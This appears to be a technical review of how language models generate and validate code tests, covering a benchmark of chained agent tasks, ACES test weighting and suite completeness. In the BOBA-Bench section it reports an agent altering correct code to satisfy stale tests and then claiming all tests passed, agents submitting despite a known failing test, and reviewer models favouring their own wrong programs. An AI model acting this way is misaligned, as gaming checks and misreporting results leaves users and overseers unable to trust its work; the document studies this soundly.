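Many generated tests are wrong. Deleting every test that the program fails leaves only tests that run and pass, but their expected results may still be wrong. According to Chu and colleagues, feedback from running tests helps models produce tests that work, but its effect on whether the expected results are right varies between studies.

A failure means that the test or the program is wrong, and deleting the test assumes that the program is right. Suppose a model writes six tests for the program that uses round():

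| Test | Is the test correct? | Result | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 → 2 | yes | pass | kept |
| 2.7 → 3 | yes | pass | kept |
| 3.5 → 4 | yes | pass | kept |
| 3.2 → 4 | no | fail | deleted |
| 2.5 → 3 | yes | fail | deleted |
| 4.5 → 5 | yes | fail | deleted |

The three remaining tests are all correct, so the share of correct tests has risen from five in six to 100%. But the suite can no longer show that the program is wrong. If the model had also written the faulty test 2.5 → 2, that test would have stayed in the suite.

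The damage is easy to overlook because most deleted tests may be wrong. Suppose that 30 of every 100 tests are wrong and fail on any program, and that each of the other 70 has a 20% chance of exposing a wrong program. If ten programs each have a suite of 100 tests and nine of the programs are correct, the rule deletes about 314 tests, 300 of them wrong. A reviewer would find that 96% of the deleted tests were wrong. But the other 14 are the tests that exposed the one wrong program, and without them its suite can't detect the error.

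Deleting failed tests is reasonable when the program is known to be correct and the tests only need to check that its behaviour stays the same. ConVerTest reduces the risk of deleting valid tests by filtering with the program that has the most agreement, but if that program is wrong, the filter still removes the tests that would have revealed the error.

### BOBA-Bench

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when agents rely on their own tests and nobody checks the result. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made. Language models wrote the specifications from the tests the developers had added, and models from three families checked each specification against those tests. The developers'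 own code passes all of the hidden tests at every step.

The agent never sees the hidden tests. It starts each request in a new conversation, with the code it left after the previous request. It doesn't learn whether that code was correct or that the request is part of a chain.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times, using the same agent software. They completed about 95% of single requests but 51% of chains, ranging from 39% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for its Claude Opus 5.5. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all of the chain's hidden tests, even if something went wrong along the way. Nothing went wrong at any step in about 40% of attempts, which is close to the roughly 36% (0.95<sup>20</sup>) that a steady 5% failure rate would produce over 20 requests.

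Agents worked almost as well on their own code as on the developers' code if their own code had passed the hidden tests. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and only 27% of the hidden tests that failed during a chain of requests ever passed again.

### What a passing run was worth

The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. But submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, and the rate for all submissions was 8.6%. A passing run therefore multiplied the odds that the work was right by only about 1.04, compared with about 2 for complete agreement in Valentin and colleagues' experiments.

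Testing may still have prevented many mistakes before submission, because agents repair their programs when tests fail. These figures can't show whether it did, since the study had no agents that worked without tests. Harder requests may also prompt more testing. In a separate sample of 600 requests, agents had written test files for 22% of the requests they got wrong and 10% of those they got right.

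Some of the failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. A model re-ran disputed cases and attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it, but no person checked its labels. Even if all 795 had followed a passing run, not counting them as failures would still leave submissions with a passing run failing about 6% of the time, compared with about 9% for the rest.

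Cuadron and Gupta describe a mistake that appears in both an agent's code and its checks. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, had added three decorators (labels placed above a Python function to change how it works) to a project for building command-line programs. Each worked on its own, as the request required. The next request asked for all three to work together on one function but didn't specify what should happen if one appeared alone. In a fresh conversation, the agent concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. It checked only the combined form, which worked, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed. Five of the ten models made this mistake on their first attempt.

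In another case, the visible tests were wrong. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had written a function that correctly left out a colon, but two old tests in the project still required it. While working on a later request, the model saw these tests fail and confirmed that they had failed before its change. It then broke the correct code by adding the colon "so all tests pass", and reported that all 87 tests passed.

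Sometimes an agent sees a test fail and submits its work anyway. This happened in at least 43 of the 300 failed requests in the smaller sample. In each, the agent's output named a test that was still failing the last time the agent ran it, and that test also failed under the hidden grader.

### Suites written from the specification alone

Tests written from the specification can't copy the program. To see how well this works, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites without seeing a program, eight suites for one request from each project. They ran the suites on the developers' correct program and, when the model had gotten the request wrong itself, on the model's wrong programs. The other two models are Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI. The brackets give 95% intervals, and the last column is calculated from the two rates.

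| Model | Suites that the correct program passes | Suites that reject the model's own wrong programs | Projects with a wrong program | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% [47.9, 63.7] | 13.0% [1.0, 28.9] | 7 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% [28.7, 42.5] | 68.5% [42.5, 92.7] | 8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% [23.4, 37.0] | 50.8% [23.3, 78.3] | 10 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% [35.0, 49.6] | 83.5% [67.0, 97.5] | 20 | 2.6 |

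Of the four models, Fable 5 writes test suites that accept correct programs most often but reject wrong ones least often, by far. Both rates are needed to judge a suite, because one that accepts every program would score 100% on the first and one that rejects every program would score 100% on the second. Kimi K3's suites reject 68.5% of wrong programs but also 64.5% of correct ones, so rejecting two-thirds of programs at random would work about as well.

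Fable 5's suites reject the correct program more often (44.1%) than they reject the model's own wrong programs (13.0%). Suppose 800 of 1,000 programs are correct. At these rates, Fable 5's suites would accept 447 correct programs and 174 wrong ones, so the share of correct programs would fall from 80% before testing to 72% among those accepted. GLM-5.2's suites would accept 338 correct programs and 33 wrong ones, raising the share to 91%.

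If Fable 5 misread a request the same way when writing the program and the test suite, that would explain this pattern. However, the two columns cover different projects. Every request had a correct program available, but the second column includes only projects for which the model wrote a wrong program, and those requests were probably harder or less clear.

The second column is also based on very little data. Fable 5's figure covers only seven projects, so a single project can move it by 14 points and could account for almost all of its 13.0%. GPT-5.6's interval runs from 23% to 78%, so its suites could be useful or worse than guessing. GLM-5.2 has the most data, and its suites probably distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, since even at the unfavourable ends of its two intervals, a pass is slight evidence that a program is correct.

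The share of suites that ran was 89.4% for Fable 5, 85.3% for Kimi K3, 75.8% for GPT-5.6 and 87.3% for GLM-5.2. The table doesn't show whether the other two rates include the suites that didn't run. If those suites count as rejecting a program, they lower the first rate and raise the second. In that case, GPT-5.6's working suites would accept the correct program about 40% of the time, instead of 30%. About 11% of Fable 5's suites didn't run, which could account for most of its 13.0% on the second rate.

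One bad test is enough to make a correct program fail, so the pass rate for correct programs can be low even when most of the tests are right. If a suite had ten tests and each was right 94% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only 54% of the time.

### Asking a model to review the work

An agent could hand the finished program to a reviewer instead of relying on a test suite. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 1,090 wrong programs, 109 from each model. For each wrong program, the reviewers also judged a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Reviewers could write and run tests, and the researchers removed information that identified the author. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting every program.

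| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more wrong programs than any other reviewer, but it rejected correct ones almost as often. The reviewers' own tests didn't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones well either. Opus 5.5's tests did best, but they accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in only 12.8% of pairs.

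Models also accepted their own wrong programs more often than those written by other models. The three OpenAI reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of other models'. The OpenAI reviewers also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, so they favored their own programs whether right or wrong. This may be because a reviewer interprets a request the same way it did when it wrote the program.

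The 53% figure doesn't apply to ordinary bugs. An agent had already submitted each of the incorrect programs as finished, so the easy mistakes were mostly gone. Some programs also broke behaviour from earlier requests, which a reviewer may have had no reason to check.

A reviewing model from another company may avoid the preference, but it can still fail on the same requests. When two models both failed in a chain of requests, their first failures were on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected if the positions were independent.

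### One message from outside

If agents fail mainly because they don't detect their mistakes, telling them about the failures should help. In a further experiment, whenever the hidden tests failed after a request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that outside verification had failed, but not why, and gave it one chance to repair its work before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, and the interval for the gain excluded zero for seven of the ten models.

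The message helped more than the chance to look again. In an earlier version of the experiment with a single conversation per chain, the message led five models to repair 29% to 45% of their mistakes. Starting a fresh conversation on the same faulty code, without the message, did not make the next request more likely to succeed. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after a failed one, although the repaired mistakes may have been the easier ones.

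GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its mistakes after the bare message and 46% when the message named the failing tests. With the bare message repeated, it took three rounds to repair 44%. But repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points in the main experiment.

The researchers also tested false alarms by sending the message after some correct submissions. For GPT-5.6, on 100 chains, completion was 44% with no messages and 60% with messages only after real failures. It was 58% when one correct submission in ten also triggered a message, and 47% when half did. GPT-5.6's own suites rejected the correct program about 70% of the time, a higher false-alarm rate than any in this experiment. They also missed about half of its wrong programs, whereas the hidden tests had caught every failure. Replacing the outside message with those suites would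 therefore probably lose most or all of the gain in completion.

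## Can the pattern of agreement show which tests are wrong?

A developer with no hidden tests and no known solution still has the pass matrix, and its pattern of passes and failures might show which tests to distrust. Sun and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind. Their method, ACES, rates each test by how well it agrees with the other tests. They prove that, under two assumptions, the expected rating separates helpful tests from misleading ones without any outside standard.

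### Discriminative power

Sun and colleagues start from the observation that choosing a program is a ranking problem. What matters about a test is whether it moves correct programs above wrong ones. They define a test's discriminative power as the rate at which correct programs pass it minus the rate at which wrong programs do:

δ<sub>j</sub> = P(passes j | correct) − P(passes j | wrong).

A test with a positive δ is informative, and one with a negative δ is misleading. If δ is zero, the test has no effect on the ranking on average.

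A test can be incorrect and still have discriminative power. Suppose a request doesn't specify what a rounding program should do with text, and a test requires an error message. If 67% of correct programs happen to give one and only 20% of wrong programs do, the test has a discriminative power of 0.47. It helps the ranking even though the user never asked for an error message, and a filter that removed every faulty test would lose that benefit.

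Sun and colleagues prove that, if the tests are independent, their bound on the chance of choosing a wrong program is lowest when each informative test is weighted in proportion to its δ and every misleading test has a weight of zero. But calculating δ requires knowing which programs are correct.

### Holding out one test at a time

ACES estimates discriminative power from the matrix alone. The simpler of its two versions, ACES-C, works like this:

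1. Remove any test that every program passes or every program fails.
2. Hold out one of the remaining tests.
3. Score each program by how many of the other tests it passes.
4. Form every possible pair of a program that passed the held-out test and a program that failed it. Find the share of pairs in which the passing program has the higher score, counting a tie as half. This share is called the AUC (area under the curve). It is 1 if the held-out test agrees completely with the others, and 0.5 if there is no relationship.
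5. Subtract 0.5 from the AUC, replace a negative result with zero, and multiply by p(1 − p), where p is the share of programs that pass the held-out test. The result is the test's weight.
6. Repeat for every test, then rank the programs by the total weight of the tests they pass.

The first rounding example had a correct program, a wrong one that uses round() and a wrong one that drops the fraction. When the faulty test 2.5 → 2 is held out, the correct program and the round() program each pass two of the remaining tests, and the one that drops the fraction passes none. Both wrong programs pass the held-out test. On the remaining tests, the round() program ties with the correct program and the other wrong program scores below it, so the AUC is 0.25.

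| Test | Discriminative power | AUC when held out | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 → 2 | 0 | removed in step 1 | none |
| 2.7 → 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 3.5 → 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 2.5 → 2 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |

ACES-C has given the faulty test no weight, without access to the request. The correct program now ties for first place with the round() program, which was alone in first place when programs were ranked by the number of tests they passed. This was possible because the program that drops the fraction passes the faulty test but fails the two useful ones.

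### Why agreement can track discriminative power

Sun and colleagues prove that the expected AUC of a held-out test is related to its discriminative power by

E[AUC<sub>j</sub>] − ½ = [π(1 − π) / p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>)] × (A<sub>−j</sub> − ½) × δ<sub>j</sub>.

Here π is the share of programs that are correct, p<sub>j</sub> is the share that pass test j, and A<sub>−j</sub> is the probability that a correct program scores higher than a wrong one on the other tests, again counting ties as half.

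The proof compares a random program that passed test j with a random one that failed it. The other tests rank the passing program higher with probability A<sub>−j</sub> if only that program is correct, 1 − A<sub>−j</sub> if only the failing program is correct, and one half if both are correct or both are wrong. The first case is more common than the second when δ<sub>j</sub> is positive and less common when it is negative. Multiplying by p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>), as in step 5, removes the part of the formula that depends on how hard the test is. What remains is nearly proportional to δ<sub>j</sub>, because A<sub>−j</sub> hardly changes from one test to the next in a large suite.

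A test's weight depends on whether A<sub>−j</sub> is above one half. Suppose half the programs are correct, and a test passes 90% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones. If the other tests rank a correct program above a wrong one 80% of the time (A<sub>−j</sub> = 0.8), this test has an expected AUC of 0.64 and gets a positive weight. If they do so only 20% of the time, its expected AUC is 0.36 and it gets no weight.

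The proof needs two assumptions. The first is conditional independence between a program's results on different tests, which is why two wrong programs come out even in the proof. The second is that tests are informative on average, by a margin that depends on the number of tests m:

average δ > 2√(ln 2 / m).

The average must exceed about 0.07 with 500 tests and about 0.17 with 100 tests. Meeting this condition guarantees that A<sub>−j</sub> is above one half. The condition can hold with any number of misleading tests, as long as the informative ones outweigh them.

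The other version, ACES-O, drops the second assumption but has no comparable guarantee. It shortlists programs by majority vote, which here means ranking them by the number of tests they pass. It then repeatedly adjusts the weights, recalculating each AUC under the current weights, so a test that looked misleading at first can regain weight. Sun and colleagues constructed an example in which four of ten tests were strongly misleading. ACES-O identified all six informative tests, while ACES-C identified only two.

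### Estimating doctors' errors without knowing the truth

Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of people who record facts about patients when nobody knows the true answers. The procedure starts with a guess at each true answer, which *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) says usually comes from a majority vote. It then does two things in turn until the results stop changing:

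- It estimates each person's error rates as if the current guesses were true.
- It revises the guesses, giving more influence to people with lower estimated error rates.

A year later, Skene co-authored *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), in which ten anaesthetists judged fitness for surgery from data on 200 patients. The researchers used a maximum likelihood method to estimate each patient's "true" fitness category. They put "true" in quotation marks, which is apt because the estimate came from the anaesthetists' own judgements.

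This applies to programs if we treat each program as a patient and each test as a doctor who judges whether the program is correct. A test's sensitivity is the share of correct programs it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong programs it fails. Its discriminative power is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which medical statisticians call Youden's J.

The method can find real errors. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to an AI system that identifies tissue from microscope slides. The adapted method found the system's main mistakes, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without using labels, and a comparison with the true labels confirmed them. But it also started with an initial estimate of the answer for each slide, so it didn't rely on the votes alone.

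Dawid and Skene's model relies on assumptions much like those of ACES. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls conditional independence the key assumption and describes the model as a simplified version of reality that has proved very useful. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) also assumes that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. It says that this assumption or a variant is needed because of "an inherent ±1 sign ambiguity". Reversing every true answer would make each good classifier an equally bad one without changing any predictions.

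Researchers resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the observers are better than chance. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) chooses between the two solutions by comparing their values of Youden's J. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines the judgements of language models, starts every accuracy at a value between 0.5 and 1 in its version of Dawid and Skene's procedure.

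### How well ACES works

In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all the programs and tests. The table shows the percentage of each method's first choices that were correct.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single program, no selection | 68.38 | 58.75 | 66.80 |
| Majority voting | 80.49 | 69.51 | 68.62 |
| CodeT | 78.05 | 67.87 | 71.90 |
| ACES-C | 82.93 | 71.34 | 71.19 |
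| ACES-O | **84.15** | **74.39** | **72.37** |

The gain over majority voting on HumanEval was six problems out of 164. On MBPP, ACES-O beat CodeT, which gives higher scores to large groups of programs that pass the same tests, by about two problems out of 427. A method that also examines the programs' code reached 75.88% on MBPP, so the matrix leaves out some useful information.

Sun and colleagues also used the benchmarks' own verdicts on the programs to calculate each test's true discriminative power. On problems with both correct and wrong programs, ACES-C gave a positive weight to at least 94.8% of the informative tests. It was much worse at identifying misleading tests, which made up 18.8% of the tests on HumanEval and 26.3% on MBPP. About half of the misleading tests on HumanEval and about two-thirds of those on MBPP still received a positive weight. Most of these errors involved tests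 with a discriminative power near zero, which do little harm.

Sun and colleagues also tried deleting the tests that ACES-C rated as misleading and counting the rest equally. This beat majority voting by 0.6 points on HumanEval and 0.7 on MBPP, but made no difference on HumanEval+. Most of ACES-C's gain therefore comes from giving good tests more weight. The weighting is useful for choosing a program, but these results are weak support for using ACES-C to identify wrong tests.

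The results depended heavily on average test quality. The second assumption held on 71.1% of the 239 MBPP tasks that had both correct and wrong programs.

| MBPP tasks, by average discriminative power | Majority voting | ACES-C | ACES-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | at least 97% | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| Middle | 35 of 89 | 46 of 89 | 52 of 89 |
| Low | at most 1 of 14 | at most 1 of 14 | at most 1 of 14 |

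On 52 tasks the average was zero or negative, so the second assumption failed. ACES-O still chose a correct program on 16 of them, compared with 9 for ACES-C. The method can therefore work when the proof's conditions don't hold, but it was wrong on more than two-thirds of these tasks. A developer without known solutions couldn't tell which tasks these were, because calculating the average requires knowing which programs are correct.

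GPT-3.5-Turbo is far behind current models. Sun and colleagues' appendix repeats the experiment with three newer ones, all small by today's standards, each of which wrote its own programs and tests. On HumanEval, the better version of ACES beat majority voting by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The results on LeetCodeDataset, a harder benchmark, varied more:

| Model | Single program | Majority voting | ACES-C | ACES-O |
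|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.64 | 14.04 | 17.54 | 15.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 20.54 | 23.25 | 28.07 | 21.49 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 20.68 | 17.11 | 25.00 | 19.74 |

For two of the three models, counting passes was worse than not selecting at all, but ACES-C improved on both. This is probably the best evidence for the method, since it helped most where counting passes failed. ACES-O, which did best in the main experiment, did worse than majority voting with one model and worse than no selection with another, so it would be hard to know in advance which version to use.

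### One matrix, two truths

Suppose a model writes four programs for the request to round halves up. Two are correct and two use round(). The model also writes six tests, of which two are correct and four contain the same misreading as the round() programs.

| Programs | 0.5 → 1 | 2.5 → 3 | 4.5 → 4 | 6.5 → 6 | 8.5 → 8 | 10.5 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that round halves up | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
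| Two that use round() | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

If we hold out the correct test 2.5 → 3, the programs that passed it each pass one of the other five tests, while the programs that failed it each pass four. The AUC is 0, so the test gets no weight. The same happens if we hold out 0.5 → 1.

If we hold out the faulty test 4.5 → 4 instead, the programs that pass it each pass three of the other tests, and the programs that fail it each pass two, so the AUC is 1. Half of the programs pass the test, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.25, or 1/8. The other three faulty tests get the same weight. The round() programs finish with a score of 0.5 and the correct programs with 0.

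If the user instead wants halves rounded to the nearest even number, and nothing else changes, then the round() programs and the four tests are correct, and ACES-C has chosen well. The matrix is the same as before, so any method that uses only the matrix must give the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

The formula has the same symmetry. Swapping "correct" and "wrong" changes the signs of both δ<sub>j</sub> and A<sub>−j</sub> − ½. Their product and π(1 − π) stay the same, so the expected AUC doesn't change.

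More sophisticated methods have the same problem. ACES-O's objective is equally high whether all the weight is on the two correct tests or on the four faulty ones. ACES-O moves toward the faulty four because it starts with equal weights, which favour the majority. Dawid and Skene's procedure, starting from a majority vote, would label the round() programs correct and conclude that the four faulty tests never err. The opposite labelling would fit the data equally well.

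Conditional independence holds under both requests, because programs of the same kind always get the same results. The requests differ on the second assumption, since the average discriminative power is −⅓ under the original request and +⅓ under the changed one. Six tests are too few to meet the formal threshold, but with 60 tests in the same proportions the threshold would be about 0.21. Both assumptions would then hold under the changed request, but only the first would hold under the original.

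### When most of the tests are correct

A shared misreading can defeat ACES even if tests are informative on average. Suppose a task has six features, and a suite has ten correct tests for each feature plus 40 faulty tests that share a misreading. Ten programs attempt the task:

| Programs | Correct tests passed | Faulty tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs | 60 | 0 | 60 |
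| Two with the misreading, which get three features right | 30 | 40 | **70** |
| Six others, which each get a different feature right | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The average discriminative power is 0.35, about twice the threshold for 100 tests. Each faulty test has a discriminative power of −0.25, so the formula predicts an AUC of 0.44, which would give the test no weight. But its actual AUC is 1. When we hold out a faulty test, the two programs that passed it still pass 69 others, more than any other program. ACES-C gives these two programs a final score of 5.45, compared with 2.25 for the correct ones.

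Here the first assumption fails. The programs that share the misreading pass every faulty test, so the proof can no longer treat two wrong programs as equal. Such overlap is common when researchers measure how often different models and attempts fail on the same cases. Sun and colleagues leave correlated tests to future work and hope that accounting for the correlations will improve the weights. Chen, Hong and colleagues also defer the problem, though they acknowledge that when a model misreads a task, its wrong tests may happen to describe what its wrong programs do.

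Modelling the dependence leaves a similar ambiguity. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) sorts classifiers into groups, each with a hidden cause that makes its members agree. According to the paper, this model is in general not identifiable, meaning that different explanations can fit the same data. One of the hidden causes could be the truth itself. In the rounding example, the four faulty tests agree because of a misreading, but the matrix would look the same if they agreed because they were right.

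### What would settle it

One verified case is enough to settle which tests are wrong in the rounding matrix. If the user confirms that 2.5 should become 3, both round() programs are wrong, and so are the four tests that only they pass. The programs must disagree on the verified case. Confirming that 2.3 should become 2 would not help, because all four programs return 2. It is therefore best to find an input on which the leading groups of programs disagree and ask someone who knows the request which output is right.

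*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used verified cases on a larger scale. Two language models classified comments in program code, and Dawid and Skene's procedure started from 400 human labels. Two classifiers alone would not have been enough, because with yes-or-no labels they yield three independent frequencies, while the model has five unknowns: how common "yes" really is, and two error rates for each classifier. With three classifiers there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns, which is why methods without human labels need at least three.

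Labels like these help with programming tests only if the same errors recur from task to task. A model may misinterpret one request but not the next, so a verified case for one task doesn't show which group of programs is right for another.

The alternative is to have good reason to believe that most tests are sound. Chen, Hong and colleagues took this approach with B4, their Bayesian method for choosing programs. Using known solutions to HumanEval, they measured how often wrong programs pass wrong tests. The rate was close to zero for most problems, so they built a low rate into the method. They also proved that the error in B4's estimated probabilities is limited by how far such assumptions are from the truth. Their reason for assuming a low rate came from checking earlier problems against an outside standard, the known solutions.

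The MBPP results give a rough idea of how strong such a belief can be. Among the 239 tasks with both correct and wrong programs, the average discriminative power was zero or negative on 52 (22%), so for a similar new task, a developer could start with about a 78% chance that the tests favour correct programs on average. Some features of a matrix, such as the number of rival groups, might improve that estimate, but finding out which ones do would again require tasks with known solutions. The 22% applies only to tests written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a developer using another model would have to measure the rate again.

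## Do more tests make a suite complete?

Even if a developer found and deleted every wrong test, the remaining suite might pass wrong programs because it tests too little. Generating more tests helps only if the new tests catch errors that the old ones miss.

### What completeness would require

A complete suite rejects every wrong program. No suite can do this if the program accepts more inputs than the suite tests, because a wrong program could return the right output on every tested input and a wrong output on another. Completeness therefore requires an assumption about which mistakes are possible. If only three wrong programs were possible, three well-chosen inputs would be enough.

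John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out what such an assumption must provide in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975). They defined two properties of rules for choosing test inputs, using words that have other meanings in psychology. A rule is "reliable" for a program if the program either passes on every set of inputs that follows the rule or fails on every such set. It is "valid" if, whenever the program has an error, at least one such set exposes it.

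If a rule has both properties and the program passes one test set, the program is correct. If it were incorrect, some test set would expose the error, and then every test set would, including the one it passed.

Consider the program that wrongly uses round() when the user wants halves rounded up:

- The rule "use any numbers with a fraction" is valid, because 2.5 exposes the error. It isn't reliable, because the program passes on 2.3 and fails on 2.5.
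- The rule "use no halves" is reliable, because the program passes every such set. It isn't valid, because no such set exposes the error.
- The rule "include 2.5" has both properties for this program. It isn't reliable for a program that rounds −14.5 to −15, since only some of the sets that include 2.5 also include a negative half.

Whether a rule has both properties thus depends on the program's errors, which the tester doesn't know. According to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), this work led to test adequacy criteria, measurable conditions for deciding whether a suite is thorough enough.

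Popular benchmarks were far from thorough. MBPP, for example, came with three tests per problem. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded existing test sets, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, report that pass rates fell by 15% with 80 times as many tests. In the ACES experiments, programs scored lower on HumanEval+, one of the expanded sets, than on HumanEval. The difference came from programs that passed every original test but failed an added one.

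### Catching most errors and catching all of them

Ma and colleagues built TCGBench to measure completeness on real mistakes. It contains 1,840 recent problems from the programming contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder, with an average of about 37 wrong submissions by the sites' users for each problem. They score suites by detection rate and by verifier accuracy, the share of problems on which a suite rejects every known wrong submission.

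These numbers can differ widely. Suppose ten problems have ten wrong submissions each, and the suites miss one submission on each of seven problems. The detection rate is 93%, but verifier accuracy is only 30%.

The researchers' own method, SAGA, shows a gap of this kind. On 270 of the newer problems, with about 41 wrong submissions and 50 tests per problem, its detection rate was 90.62% and its verifier accuracy was 32.58%. If every wrong submission had an independent 90.62% chance of rejection, a suite would reject all 41 less than 2% of the time. The misses must therefore cluster on certain problems. If every problem had 41 wrong submissions, the suites that missed any would have missed about six on average.

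Each additional wrong submission that researchers collect can lower verifier accuracy but never raise it. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show that a suite is complete, since the next wrong submission might pass. The measure is still useful for training, where a model can learn to produce wrong programs if the suite accepts even one kind of them.

The table compares SAGA with three other ways of writing 50 tests for the same 270 problems. All except TestChain take the expected results from a known correct solution.

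| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain (a model writes inputs and expected results) | 68.31% | 11.88% |
| EvalPlus (altered versions of existing inputs) | 71.12% | 15.15% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |

If correct programs always pass, passing the random tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 5, and passing SAGA's tests multiplies them by about 11. Using more random tests didn't close the gap. On the AtCoder problems in the full collection, 100 random tests had a detection rate of 82.85% and a verifier accuracy of 21.89%, while 50 SAGA tests reached 93.81% and 41.33%.

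Ma and colleagues also checked whether model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's hidden tests were correct by submitting them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Some of the rejected programs may have been correct but too slow, since contest sites also enforce time limits.

Suites built mainly from model-generated material missed human errors much more often than model errors. When the researchers plotted the error patterns, the models' patterns formed tight clusters, while people's were widely scattered. *The Specification as Quality Gate* seems to refer to this result when it describes errors in model-written checks, but the plotted errors are mistakes in programs. Because of the clustering, a suite that catches a few common model mistakes will look nearly complete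 when scored only on programs written by models.

### Why detection levels off

Suppose each test has a probability p of catching an error. If n tests do so independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the probability that at least one catches it is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

This approaches 1 as n grows. With p = 0.3, ten tests are enough for 97%.

But tests written in the same way tend to catch the same errors. Ma and colleagues allow for this by replacing n with the same kind of effective number that researchers use for panels of model judges,

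n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between the tests' results. Because this number levels off at 1/r, the probability of detection approaches

1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/r</sup>.

If each test has a 30% chance of detecting a fault (p = 0.3) and the tests are correlated with one another (r = 0.25), any number of tests detects at most as much as four independent ones would. Detection therefore levels off near 76% (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>).

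This result is only an approximation. The effective number comes from survey statistics, where it describes the variance of an average. If each of n observations has variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

which is σ² divided by the effective number. The formula therefore gives the number of independent observations that would yield an equally precise average. A suite, however, rejects a program if even one test fails, and the probability that no test fails depends on more than p and r.

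Two groups of wrong programs can have the same average catch rate and the same correlation between tests, even though only one contains programs that the tests can never catch. In two invented groups, the average test catches 30% of the programs and the correlation between tests is 0.25. In the group with hidden errors, 36.8% of the programs never fail a test of this kind, and the rest fail 47.5% of the tests. In the group with rare failures, half of the programs fail 7.1% of the tests and half fail 52.9%.

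| Number of tests | Detection by the formula | Group with hidden errors | Group with rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 63% | 76% |
| 50 | 74% | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 76% | 63% | nearly 100% |

The share of wrong programs that no test of this kind can catch determines the true ceiling. The formula estimates that ceiling from the correlation, but the same correlation can occur with a ceiling of 63% or 100%.

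On TCGBench, the detection rate leveled off below 100% as the researchers added random tests, in line with the formula. This is good evidence that extra random tests soon stop helping much, but weaker evidence that the rate has a fixed ceiling. For example, 100 random tests have about a 1% chance of catching an error that only one random input in 10,000 exposes, so the error would look undetectable even though enough tests would eventually find it.

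The formula also assumes that p and r stay the same as the suite grows, but adding tests from a different source can lower the correlation. Ma and colleagues mixed random tests from two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Averaged over suites of up to 50 tests, verifier accuracy on Codeforces problems was 20% and 17% for the models separately and 26% for the mixture.

### Coverage and mutation score

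Measuring detection directly requires a collection of wrong programs, which most developers don't have. They often rely instead on coverage and mutation score (the share of planted faults that a suite catches), which need only the program and its tests. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, such as the true and false outcomes of a simple "if".

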